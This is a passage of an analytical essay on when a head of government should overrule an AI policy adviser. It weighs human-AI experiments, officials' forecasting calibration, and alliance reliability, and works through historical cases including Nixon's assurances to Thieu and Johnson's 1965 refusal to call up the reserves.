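Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

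The average combines very different results. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, letting the person decide produced results 0.54 standard deviations worse than using the AI. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In a bird identification test, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly presents a model in which leaning towards the AI's advice improves results if the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt them if it is less accurate.

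A leader with a worse record than the adviser's seems comparable to the people judging hotel reviews. But Vaccaro and colleagues did not test private knowledge as a factor, and the results varied greatly between experiments.

These experiments also predate today's language models, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. That review describes a 2024 trial in which doctors scored only slightly higher on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

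An experiment on lie detection gives a rough upper limit on how often overrides were right. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate were themselves 76% accurate. If each answer was either "lie" or "truth", they rejected 14 more correct predictions than incorrect ones in every 100. The model made only 10 errors per 100, so they rejected at most 10 incorrect predictions and 24 correct ones. At most 10 of those 34 overrides, or 29%, were therefore right.

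In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often people are right when an AI model is wrong. They gave a varied set of questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 people. The model answered 69% correctly. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so they could have corrected at most a third of its errors, and models have improved a great deal since. Handing questions to people when the model was unsure raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong.

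In another part of the study, the researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it had the lowest confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, slightly above the model's own. Most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers, and they didn't get significantly better at catching its mistakes.

People do better in some experiments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 participants who saw only an AI's prediction ended up more accurate than the AI, though some may have been lucky. Fewer beat the AI when its explanations were persuasive.

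Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates, and the teams beat both the people and the AI systems alone. The researchers designed the questions to be hard for both people and AI, and the AI systems were right only 30% to 80% of the time, so the players had many errors to correct. But when a team had a wrong answer, one of its two AI teammates agreed with it and the other had the correct answer, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. A leader who asks several chatbots until one agrees could make the same mistake.

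Pooling separate opinions may work better than letting one person overrule an AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. A leader who keeps information secret can't easily use this method, because nobody else can form an independent opinion of it.

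### Why leaders might do worse

Political leaders get far less practice than people in these fields. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and the researchers still could not reliably identify the good ones. A leader may override an adviser on a major question a dozen times in a career. If the leader refuses a ceasefire, nobody learns what it would have brought, just as nobody saw what the detained defendants would have done if released. The bail researchers could estimate what the defendants would have done because dozens of judges received similar cases, but a country has one leader at a time.

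In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, describes why it is hard to tell how well officials judge odds. If a general says there is a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, the estimate may have been bad or the general unlucky. Checking many such estimates together would help show which, but important events are rare, officials seldom state odds, and the most important judgements are often classified. Without feedback, people can easily come to believe that they are good at estimating odds.

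Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 estimates of the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they put the chance at 90%, the statements were true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every estimate.

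The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. Friedman gave some of them a statement, such as that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and gave others the opposite statement. The average chances they assigned to the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. An official who asks "Will the ally send air defences?" may therefore get a higher estimate than one who asks "Will the ally stay out of it?" and subtracts the answer from 100%.

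Overconfidence of this size could make an override more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the leader is 90% sure that the air defences will come, and that refusing the ceasefire is the better choice in 8 cases out of 10 if they do and never if they don't. The leader would then expect to be right 72% of the time. If claims held with 90% confidence come true only 57% of the time, the override is right about 46% of the time.

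The officials answered 30 to 40 questions in an online survey, and would have taken more care over a real decision. Most of the questions were about facts, and few of the officials can have had inside information about them. Other researchers found the opposite bias in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious. The officials' bias also seems fairly easy to reduce. Those who spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence made noticeably better estimates.

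### Why leaders might do better

Leaders have better contacts than almost anyone in these studies. They talk directly to other leaders, who decide what their own countries will do, whereas the car-parts buyers talked to suppliers about what customers would want. The buyers' success with new parts suggests that contacts are most useful when there are few records. That could apply to a new government or an unfamiliar kind of crisis, though an AI adviser that has learned from a great deal of history has more relevant information than a stocking tool with no sales figures.

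Leaders also hold information that they keep from their own staff. The judges' extra information was mostly in a report that the algorithm didn't use, and much of it was minor. A head of government might be one of three people who know that an ally has agreed to join a war, and that fact could change the right decision far more than a defendant's address could. But secrecy makes the fact harder to check, because nobody else in the government could notice a misunderstanding.

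The strongest argument for leaders is that they create some of the facts themselves. A leader who has secretly promised an ally never to sign a separate peace, or has already decided to resign in the spring, knows something an adviser can only guess. Nobody in Friedman's surveys was estimating the chances of their own decisions. But leaders still have to forecast the effects of their decisions, and one who is sure of refusing a ceasefire can be badly wrong about how the enemy will respond. The sales planners knew about their own companies' promotions and still tended to raise their forecasts too far.

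### A starting estimate

When there are two options and overrides lower accuracy, fewer than half of the overrides are right. This happened in the lie-detection experiment, where at most 3 in 10 were right. The sales planners moved their forecasts in the right direction about two times in three, and about four times in five when they made large downward changes. For a leader's untested claim, this evidence seems consistent with a success rate anywhere from 3 in 10 to 2 in 3. The lower half of that range is more likely if the adviser has a much better record than the leader. Overrides based on a specific fact could do better where the adviser has little data, as with the suppliers' news about new parts.

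This inference is weak. The low figure comes from detecting lies, which people are bad at. The high figure comes from getting a direction right, which is easier than choosing a better strategy. None of the studies involved a head of government or a choice between war and peace.

A government that recorded how often its own leader's overrides proved right would have more relevant evidence, but it would need many overrides to estimate the success rate precisely. If 10 of the first 20 proved right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

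## Testing a private assurance from an ally

A government without a long record of overrides has to judge each claim of private knowledge on its merits. In the ceasefire example, the promised air defences justify fighting on only if the ally really made the promise, meant it, and will be able to keep it when the time comes.

A signed letter or a note-taker's record can make it almost certain that the ally made the promise. It is usually less clear whether the ally meant it and will be able to keep it, and these doubts compound. If there is a 70% chance that the ally meant the promise, and a 70% chance that an ally who meant it can keep it, there is only about a 50% chance that the promised air defences will arrive.

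### Nixon's letters to Thieu

In late 1972 President Richard Nixon made Nguyen Van Thieu, the president of South Vietnam, a written promise that the United States did not keep. The United States and North Vietnam had almost agreed on a ceasefire under which American troops would go home but North Vietnamese troops already in the South could stay. Thieu objected because he expected North Vietnam to resume the war once the Americans had left.

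Nixon responded with promises and threats. In a letter of 14 November, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam* file, he gave Thieu his "absolute assurance" that he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action" if North Vietnam broke the agreement. On 17 December he wrote that he would go ahead without Thieu if necessary. He made his strongest promise on 5 January, in *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu* (1973), writing that the United States would "respond with full force" if Thieu joined the settlement and North Vietnam violated it.

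South Vietnam signed on 27 January. In *After 1975*, Thieu's private secretary, Hoàng Đức Nhã, writes that it signed after receiving these assurances. The US Defense Department's *No Peace in Indochina*, a chapter of an official history, puts more weight on the threat to sign without Thieu.

Few people in Washington knew about the letters. Richard Holbrooke, a former American diplomat, reviewed a book based on Thieu's copies in *Promises, Promises*, published in The New Republic. He writes that even James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in July 1973 and might have had to carry out the promise, did not know of them. Holbrooke thinks Congress would have repudiated the promise.

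North Vietnam tested the promise within weeks. By the end of February, American analysts had detected 500 tanks moving south. On 14 March Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, urged two or three days of air strikes on the supply routes through Laos. Nixon approved the planning, but on 20 March he wondered aloud whether destroying "a few trucks and tanks" justified the mission. The next day a White House lawyer told him that investigators of the Watergate break-in were getting closer to him, and that evening he postponed the strikes indefinitely. In April he bombed North Vietnamese positions around one town in Laos, but he never struck the supply routes.

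Congress then removed the option by voting on 30 June to forbid any spending after 15 August 1973 on combat in or over Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia. It also cut military aid, providing $700 million of the $1.45 billion the administration requested for the financial year that began in July 1974. When Nixon resigned that August, his successor, Gerald Ford, wrote to Thieu that existing American commitments were still valid.

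According to the Defense Department history, Thieu and his generals overestimated the support they would get. Thieu refused to give up any territory, which spread his forces thinly and left him short of mobile reserves. His army kept using supplies at the normal rate, partly because the American ambassador had stopped a US general from explaining the coming cuts.

North Vietnam launched its final offensive in March 1975. Thieu sent an aide, Nguyen Tien Hung, to Washington to plead for help, with copies of 31 letters from Nixon and Ford. On 9 April the White House said that the 1973 law had ruled out military action. Hung made two of the letters public on 30 April, the day Saigon fell. Senators soon asked for copies. Ford refused in a letter now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nixon* file, adding that neither his administration nor Nixon's had ever regarded the letters as binding.

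### Why the promise failed

Nobody disputes that Nixon made the promise, but whether he meant it is still contested. Some of his actions suggest he did. He bombed North Vietnam heavily in December 1972, rushed more than 105,000 pieces of equipment to the South, and had officers plan new strikes in the spring. But Webb and Poole (2007), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1971–1973*, conclude from military records that after May 1972 the administration was mainly trying to ensure a "decent interval" between the peace accords and the end of South Vietnam. Both could be true if Nixon meant to punish violations in 1973 but not to defend South Vietnam indefinitely.

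The law prevented Nixon from keeping the promise after August 1973, but it does not explain why he failed to keep it in March and April of that year, when his defence secretary, Elliot Richardson, was telling Congress that the president still had the authority to strike. Public opinion, Watergate and Nixon's own doubts seem to have stopped him before the law did.

### What an adviser without the letters would have predicted

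Suppose Thieu had had an AI adviser in January 1973 that could read American newspapers, speeches in Congress and battlefield reports, but not Nixon's private letters to him. The adviser would already have known of the promise in a weaker form, because Nixon had said in public that the United States would react vigorously to violations. The White House argued in April 1975 that the private exchanges did not differ in substance from the public ones. It had an interest in playing down the private exchanges, and Holbrooke calls their wording too strong for public consumption. Still, Nixon made the public and private promises at the same time and for similar reasons, so anyone who counted them as separate evidence would have been overconfident.

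The adviser would also have known that the last American troops were leaving and that many in Congress wanted nothing more to do with the war. It might have given a round of bombing in 1973 some chance and a later rescue very little. This is a guess made with hindsight, but Hoàng, a member of Thieu's government, reached a similar view from similar sources. He followed American news reports and politicians, and argued that South Vietnam should not count on the promises. Almost nobody in the cabinet agreed. He admits that his view was a hunch with little analysis behind it, and people tend to exaggerate their foresight in memoirs. He says Thieu told him, while the two were drafting Thieu's resignation speech, that he had been right.

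An AI adviser that was right about the bombers could still have misjudged the war. In March 1973 Richardson told Nixon that South Vietnam was stronger than its enemy, and an adviser that relied on such reports might have agreed. By December a senior Pentagon analyst was calling South Vietnam's prospects without American intervention "grim".

Reading the letters should probably not have changed any advice about signing. Nixon's envoys had already told Thieu in person that the United States might settle without him, and South Vietnam depended on American supplies. Signing was the better option whether or not Nixon kept his word.

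The promise mattered more for what to do next. A government may try to hold every district if it can rely on American bombers, but otherwise it should pull back to land it can defend and save its ammunition. The letters were weak evidence that the bombers would come, because Nixon badly needed Thieu's signature and had reason to write them whether or not he was sincere. They also contained warnings. In November Nixon wrote that he could react effectively only if he had public support, and in January that the recent actions of Congress had borne out his earlier warnings. He was pressing Thieu to sign, but he also had an insider's view of whether he could deliver. After reading the letters, the adviser should perhaps have slightly raised its estimate of the chance of bombing in the next few months, and still advised Thieu to plan for a war without American bombers.

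By May 1973 North Vietnam had repeatedly broken the agreement, and the supply routes were intact. By mid-August the promise was worthless, and anyone could learn that from American law without seeing the letters.

### How often allies keep written promises

A leader can also ask how often allies keep their promises in general. The best figures are for written alliances. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that states honoured their commitments about 75% of the time in alliances from 1816 to 1944. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* finds that, over two hundred years, allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by a war. Reliability was lower after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure among those larger alliances.

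Other researchers have arrived at very different numbers. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, reviews the dispute for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

| Estimate | Period | Share of alliances honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies from 1980 | to 1965 | 27% and 23% |
| Leeds | 1816–1944 | about 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% (41% for defence pacts) |
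| *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* | 200 years | about two-thirds |

Much of the difference comes from what researchers count as a promise. The 1980 studies asked whether states joined their allies' wars, although some treaties only require a state to stay neutral or to consult. Leeds and colleagues looked at what each treaty required and got a much higher figure. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann followed their approach but added the years after 1945, when, in their data, the United States honoured no alliance commitments.

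Storm considers that result misleading. Wars between states have been rare since 1945, so the sample is small. It also leaves out every alliance that worked by deterring an attack. A state counts as honouring a defence pact only if it enters the war, however many weapons or ships it sends.

For the leader in the ceasefire example, the missing successes matter less than Storm's point about help short of war. The leader wants to know what the ally will do if the fighting goes on, and a secret promise cannot deter an enemy who has not heard of it. An ally that sent air defences without joining the war would have kept its promise to this leader, but would count as a failure in these data. Allies may also keep such promises more often, because sending equipment is easier than going to war.

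Leeds also found that allies break their word more often when their power or way of making policy has changed since they formed the alliance, and that violations are more common among major powers and non-democracies. The United States of 1973 was a democracy, but it was also a major power, and Congress was taking control of war policy from a president who would resign within 20 months.

### Whether secrecy weakens a promise

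There seems to be no similar count of leaders' private promises to each other, so it is unclear how far the alliance figures apply to them. There are theoretical reasons to expect secret promises to be less reliable, but also reasons to expect them to be more so.

The argument against private assurances is that they are easy to break. Many scholars hold that a leader who speaks in public will suffer for backing down in front of voters and other governments, while private words are easy to dismiss. Katagiri and Min criticise this view in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, uses a game-theoretic model to show that a private threat, though less credible, can work as well as a public one, because a leader who gives in to it secretly is protected from punishment at home. Secrecy would presumably also protect a leader who drops a private promise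 to an ally.

However, an audience only holds leaders to promises that it wants them to keep. Nixon had said in public that he would react to violations, but failing to do so seems to have done him little political harm, because few Americans wanted more bombing. Publishing his January letter at once would still have helped Thieu, because if Congress had repudiated it, as Holbrooke expects, Thieu would have learned two years earlier that he could not rely on it.

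Yarhi-Milo (2013) makes the case for secret promises in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, a study of secret reassurances between enemies. Its cases include Nixon's reassurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and the talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo accord of 1993. When a leader who faces strong opposition at home makes such an offer, the enemy could damage the leader politically by revealing it. The leader cannot control that risk, so the enemy can treat the leader's willingness to run it as a sign of good faith.

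The threat of exposure works less well between allies. Thieu could have embarrassed Nixon by publishing the letters in 1973, but he would have angered the government that armed him. By the time Hung published two of them, Nixon had been out of office for more than eight months. The threat only works if the recipient can carry it out without serious harm to himself while the giver still has something to lose. Exposure also punishes a leader for making the promise, whether or not the leader keeps it, and it cannot produce the parliamentary votes that keeping the promise may require.

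Allies also deceive each other. *To Disclose or Deceive?* (Haas and Yarhi-Milo, 2021) examines what governments tell friendly states about their secret plans to use force, and finds strategies ranging from collusion to lying. The choice depends partly on what a government would lose by deceiving its ally. A leader who has received a promise can ask what the ally who made it would lose by lying. In January 1973, Nixon would have lost little by making a false promise, but he might have lost Thieu's signature by admitting his doubts.

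Actions are harder to fake than words, even in secret. *Covert Communication*, by Carson and Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments convey their intentions through covert action, such as Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia. But secrecy also limits how an ally can prepare. *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders* points out that stationing soldiers on an ally's territory would reveal a secret alliance. The adviser should therefore not treat a lack of visible preparation as strong evidence that a secret promise is false, though the ally should still be able to show the leader some preparation in private.

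### The leader's own secret promise

A leader who has made a secret promise knows that it exists and whether it was sincere, and often has the power to keep it. Such a promise can come close to a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the AI lacks and that justifies overriding its strategy.

By October 1962 the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States had Jupiter missiles in Turkey. President John F. Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the Jupiters would be removed. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls this a "hedged promise" to withdraw them at some future time. Kennedy refused to put the trade in writing, according to Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), which reprints research by the National Security Archive. Another Portside posting says only nine American officials, including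 Kennedy, knew of the deal. Most of his advisers did not know about it. The US Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963, and National Security Archive (2023) research shows that its leaders did not know why the work was urgent.

The United States kept Kennedy's promise to an enemy, though it was unwritten and hedged, but broke a written, emphatic promise to an ally. Kennedy could keep his promise by ordering his own forces to act, without a vote in Congress, and he did so within six months, while he was still president.

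Suppose Kennedy had asked an AI adviser in November 1962 how to use the Jupiter missiles in future arms talks. Without information about the secret deal, the adviser might have recommended trading the missiles, which he had already agreed to remove. Its inputs would also have been misleading, because officials hid the deal. In a popular account of the crisis, Kennedy accepted a mild letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and ignored a second one that demanded the removal of the missiles from Turkey. According to an article on History News Network, recordings of Kennedy's meetings prove that this story was invented to conceal the trade. An adviser that had learned from the popular account could overestimate what threats alone achieve.

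A leader's promise does not always reliably predict what that leader will do. In January 1973, Nixon promised South Vietnam's President Thieu that the United States would respond with full force if North Vietnam violated the peace settlement. By March, he was wondering whether a few trucks justified a response.

### What to ask about an assurance

The aide should put four questions to the leader who claims to have an assurance, and where possible to the ally:

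- What were the exact words? "We won't abandon you" is compatible with sending blankets. A promise of two air defence batteries by 1 June is something the ally can clearly keep or break. Nixon never defined how serious a violation had to be, or how long the bombing would last. If the leader remembers only the gist of a call, the aide should find the note-taker's record.
- What are the conditions? Storm notes that American obligations under a pact for South-East Asia covered only communist aggression, so the pact did not oblige the United States to defend Pakistan when India attacked it in 1971. Nixon's condition was public support, which he was already losing.
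- Who else must consent? For air defences this could include the ally's parliament, its coalition partners, and the country that made the equipment. The aide should also ask whether the ally's defence minister knows. If not, as with Schlesinger, nobody can have budgeted or planned for the promise.
- What has the ally done to prepare? It could have chosen the batteries, trained crews or booked transport. Preparation shows that an ally is able to help, but not that it will. In April 1973 American officers had plans ready for 80 B-52 sorties a day over four days, and Nixon never gave the order. The leader can test an ally's will by asking for a small step now, such as sending an officer to choose the sites. An ally that keeps putting this off is unlikely to send the batteries by June.

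## Testing a claim about domestic political limits

A leader who wants to refuse the ceasefire may have no promise from an ally, and may instead tell the adviser, "I could never get that through at home." Few officials will contradict this, since knowing the home audience is a politician's trade. But the reply can mean several things:

- A prediction. Voters would turn against the government, or parliament would reject the ceasefire. The adviser can forecast this too, from polls and past votes.
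- A fact that few people know. The leader has promised a small coalition party never to give up the two occupied towns. Or the party whip, who organises its votes in parliament, has asked every member and found 14 who will vote against.
- An unwillingness to pay the political price. The ceasefire would pass with opposition votes, but the leader's own party would probably find a new leader within a year.

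Only the promise and the whip's count are clearly private knowledge. An aide can check the prediction, and the leader's unwillingness is a preference, which doesn't depend on private information.

The aide can usually tell whether a claimed limit is a prediction, a fact or a preference by asking, "What would happen if you tried?" A leader who answers "It would lose" is making a prediction. One who answers "Fourteen members told the whip on Tuesday that they'd vote against" is reporting a fact. "It would pass, and I'd be out by spring" is mostly a preference, though it includes a prediction about the leader's career.

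Even a good vote count rarely justifies the word "never". Suppose the government holds 160 of 300 seats and needs 151 votes. Without the 14 rebels it has 146, so it needs five of them to change their minds. If each has a 30% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least five will is about 42%. If they all decide together, it is 30%. The count also leaves out the opposition, some of whom may want a ceasefire. The aide should ask what terms the whip described, and whether anyone has asked opposition members for their views.

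### Why home politics belongs in the strategy

An adviser looking for the best terms also needs to consider whether parliament would accept them. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Robert Putnam, 1988) describes a leader in international negotiations as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with the parties, ministries and interest groups whose approval the leader needs, whether in a formal vote or not. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

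Some invented figures show how this can change the advice. Suppose a ceasefire with foreign monitors is worth 100, a plain ceasefire is worth 70, and a deal that parliament rejects is worth −20 because the enemy uses the delay to regroup. An adviser that ignores parliament will recommend the monitored deal. But if the monitored deal has a 30% chance of approval and the plain one 90%, their expected values are 16 and 61. The plain deal is better whenever the monitored deal's chance of approval is below about 68%. If a leader's private count lowers that chance from 80% to 70%, the monitored deal is still the better choice.

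Putnam also noticed that a small win-set can help a negotiator, because a government that can plausibly say its parliament won't accept a term may get a better one. Leaders are therefore practised at saying "I could never get that through" when it isn't quite true, and the aide should check that the leader isn't bargaining with the adviser out of habit.

Domestic limits can also change. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the United States promised to let its oil prices rise, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. In Putnam's account, each country had a faction that already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted without foreign pressure. So a leader may be right that parliament would reject the ceasefire as it stands, but parliament might accept it with an allied security guarantee attached.

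### The people a leader has to satisfy

The best argument for trusting leaders on domestic limits is that they personally know the people who impose those limits. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues that elites shape American decisions about the use of force more than voters do. Brookings' *The insiders' game* (2024), an announcement of a talk on her book of the same name, lists these elites as presidential advisers, legislators and military officials.

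If Saunders is right, a claim about domestic limits is often about a few dozen people. The leader has bargained with them for years and may know which senator would trade a vote for a shipyard and which general is close to resigning. An adviser working from their speeches alone sees the positions they chose to take in public. Polls don't help much either. PIPA, a research programme at the University of Maryland, found that the American public and American leaders agreed on many foreign policy issues, but that Congress frequently voted the other way. So a leader who says the legislature will refuse something popular may well be right.

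But these people also have reasons to exaggerate. A general who threatens to resign over the ceasefire may only want a larger budget. Their pressure may also be biased toward war, since Saunders told the Cato Institute that elite politics tends to make wartime policy more hawkish. A leader may therefore be right that the cabinet and the generals oppose a ceasefire, but they might have opposed almost any ceasefire. Their opposition is a real obstacle, which the leader may be able to overcome with concessions, but it is weak evidence that fighting on is wise.

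### How well politicians read the public

Claims about the wider public have a much worse record. In the 1990s many American policymakers believed voters had turned isolationist after the Cold War. Kull and Destler tested that belief in *Misreading the Public* (1999). According to Maynes's review, they interviewed 88 people who worked on foreign policy, including members of Congress, officials and journalists, and then hired pollsters from both the Bush and Clinton campaigns to survey the public. Many of the policymakers thought voters opposed foreign aid, the United Nations and sending American troops on peacekeeping missions. The polls and focus groups showed that voters did think the United States acted as the dominant world leader too often, but that they wanted to share the work with other countries rather than withdraw.

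Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, measured such errors for individual politicians. In 2014 they surveyed about 1,800 candidates for American state legislatures, including 685 who already held office. Each candidate estimated what share of people in their district would agree with each of several policies. The researchers compared the estimates with how people in those districts answered a national survey of 56,200 Americans.

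| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |
| Police may question suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% |

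The politicians overestimated support for the conservative position on all seven issues, Republicans more than Democrats. They had some sense of their districts, since their estimates were generally higher where support was higher, but the estimates were too high overall. Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. Later research in other countries has not supported this explanation.

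Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, in *Inaccurate Politicians*, tested whether politicians estimate public opinion better than ordinary people do. They interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and 488 of them (none Swiss) estimated national or regional support for eight policies. The politicians' estimates were off by 17.6 percentage points on average, compared with 20.9 for citizens, and random guesses would have been off by about 30. The politicians were wrong about which side had the majority 29% of the time, and 70% of those mistakes concerned policies on which at least 60% of people agreed.

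The same interviews included 89 serving ministers, party leaders and heads of parliamentary groups, who judged public opinion no better than the rest, although a head of government might argue that leaders are better judges than ordinary legislators. When asked to name the best judge of public opinion in their parliament, politicians chose current or former leaders more than half the time. Those named most often were no more accurate than the others.

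The errors seem to be larger in foreign policy. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates of 4,852 American foreign policy professionals with the views of 13,687 members of the public, using 24 questions from surveys between 2004 and 2024. The correlation between estimated and actual support was .06, so the professionals' estimates were almost useless for telling popular policies from unpopular ones. The professionals consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was.

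In an experiment, Kertzer and colleagues described an African country that had invaded its neighbour and was killing civilians, and asked about sending American troops. When the description included NATO support for the intervention, the professionals underestimated public support by 43 points and members of the public by 28. Officials in the executive branch and people working in Congress made similar mistakes about how much NATO's backing mattered.

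Part of politicians' error about voters may come from the way researchers ask. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to estimate their constituents' average position between left and right, and also to draw how constituents were spread across that range. The politicians overestimated their constituents' conservatism half as much in the drawings as in the single estimates. The study tested general ideology, so the result may not apply to specific policies, but it suggests that politicians know more about voters than earlier surveys showed.

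A leader might also know things about the public that none of these surveys measured. A poll records opinion before a debate, and support for the ceasefire could collapse once voters see the enemy's flag over the two towns. A poll also counts everyone equally, although a minority who will vote on the issue can matter more than a majority who won't. These are good reasons to doubt that a poll settles the question, but they don't show that the leader can forecast the public's reaction any better, and the studies give little reason to assume so.

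The aide can therefore ask the leader for a number, such as the share of voters who would accept the ceasefire, and compare it with a poll. The aide may have to persist. PoliSciData summarises two field experiments in which Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered American legislators' offices accurate data on their constituents' views. In the first experiment 11% of the offices looked at the data, and in the second 2.3% did. Those who looked did not get better at estimating their constituents' views.

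### Johnson and the reserves, 1965

President Lyndon Johnson had a domestic political limit that he did not clearly explain to his military advisers. In July 1965 South Vietnam was losing its war, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended increasing American forces there from about 75,000 to about 175,000. He also recommended asking Congress for authority to call up some 235,000 reservists and National Guard members. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted the call-up too. The army's plans for a war of this size depended on the call-up because many of its trained officers, sergeants and supply units were in the reserves.

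On 28 July Johnson announced that he would send more troops and double the monthly draft, but would not call up the reserves. He had told officials that he didn't want to provoke China and the Soviet Union. He also had a domestic reason. In mid-July he had sent word to McNamara that a large request to Congress for money would kill his domestic programme. Bills to create Medicare and to protect Black Americans' right to vote were then close to passing. He does not appear to have fully explained the domestic reason to the chiefs.

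Johnson claimed that asking Congress for a call-up would start a debate that endangered his other bills. Congress would probably have approved the request, since it had approved $700 million for the war in May with only ten votes against. His claim was partly a prediction that no poll could have tested, and as a former Senate majority leader he deserved a hearing on it. It was also partly a preference, because he ranked Medicare and voting rights above mobilising for war. Many people would agree with that ranking, but it was not private knowledge about Vietnam.

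The chiefs had to fight a large war without the reserves their plans relied on. The army filled new units with draftees and took experienced men from its forces in Europe and the United States. Its chief of staff, General Harold Johnson, warned that its quality would suffer. The chiefs kept asking for a reserve call-up, and in February 1968 their chairman brought the president a request for about 206,000 more troops, which would have required a large call-up. The president approved only a small one.

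If Johnson had told his advisers in July 1965 to plan for no reserves and no large request for money before January, they could have told him what kind of war those limits allowed. They might have proposed fewer troops or more modest aims, or said that the war wasn't worth fighting on those terms. They could also have asked when the limits would end. Medicare and the Voting Rights Act were law within ten days of his announcement, but Johnson kept most of the reserves at home for the rest of his presidency. He had other reasons by then, including the cost of the war and the fear of a wider one. Still, advisers who don't know the reason for a limit can't tell when it no longer applies.

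### Constraints and goals

Some people will object that a military adviser should not consider a leader's political fortunes at all. An officer who timed an offensive to help the president win an election would betray the troops and the voters. An AI adviser could do the same in every recommendation, and the bias might be hard to notice.

One reply is that a leader can give the adviser a limit as a constraint rather than a goal. A goal is what the adviser tries to increase, such as the leader's chance of re-election. A constraint rules some options out, for example by forbidding the use of conscripts or requiring legislative approval within 60 days. Congress's 1973 ban on bombing in Indochina was such a constraint. The adviser then looks for the best remaining strategy for the country, and has no reason to sacrifice soldiers' lives for votes.

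The adviser can also do the analysis twice, with and without the limit, and report the difference. If refusing to use conscripts would probably mean losing another 30 kilometres of territory, the leader can decide whether keeping the limit is worth that loss. Johnson never got such a comparison from the chiefs, who kept recommending the call-up he had ruled out.

This reply only partly meets the objection, because a leader can disguise a goal as a constraint. If the election is in November, "no offensive before November" is a re-election strategy. The aide can ask whether the limit would bind anyone else in the office, as a hostile majority in parliament would but this leader's poor poll ratings would not.

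Most political limits are also less absolute than a constraint. If the ceasefire has a 40% chance of passing, forbidding it treats the chance as zero and stops the adviser from looking for ways to raise the chance, such as adding the security guarantee. A leader who is unsure whether a proposal would pass should give the adviser a probability instead.

Finally, good military advice sometimes depends on a forecast of the leader's political future. A two-year plan is a bad one if the leader will probably lose office next year to a rival who would end the war. The adviser can use that forecast without favouring either candidate. But if it recommends moving the fighting to before the election, it may be hard to tell whether it is trying to finish the war in time or to help the leader win.

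## Testing a leader's reading of a rival

Suppose the leader has no promise from an ally and could get the ceasefire through parliament, but has just spent two hours with the enemy's president. The leader comes home wanting to fight on and gives this reason: "He's finished, I could see it in his face." If the leader is right, a few more months of war may bring better terms than the ceasefire the adviser recommends.

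A leader's reading of a rival from a meeting is much less clear-cut than a fact like a broken leg, but an aide can still check how accurate similar readings have been and how much of this one the AI adviser could have inferred without the meeting.

### What leaders rely on

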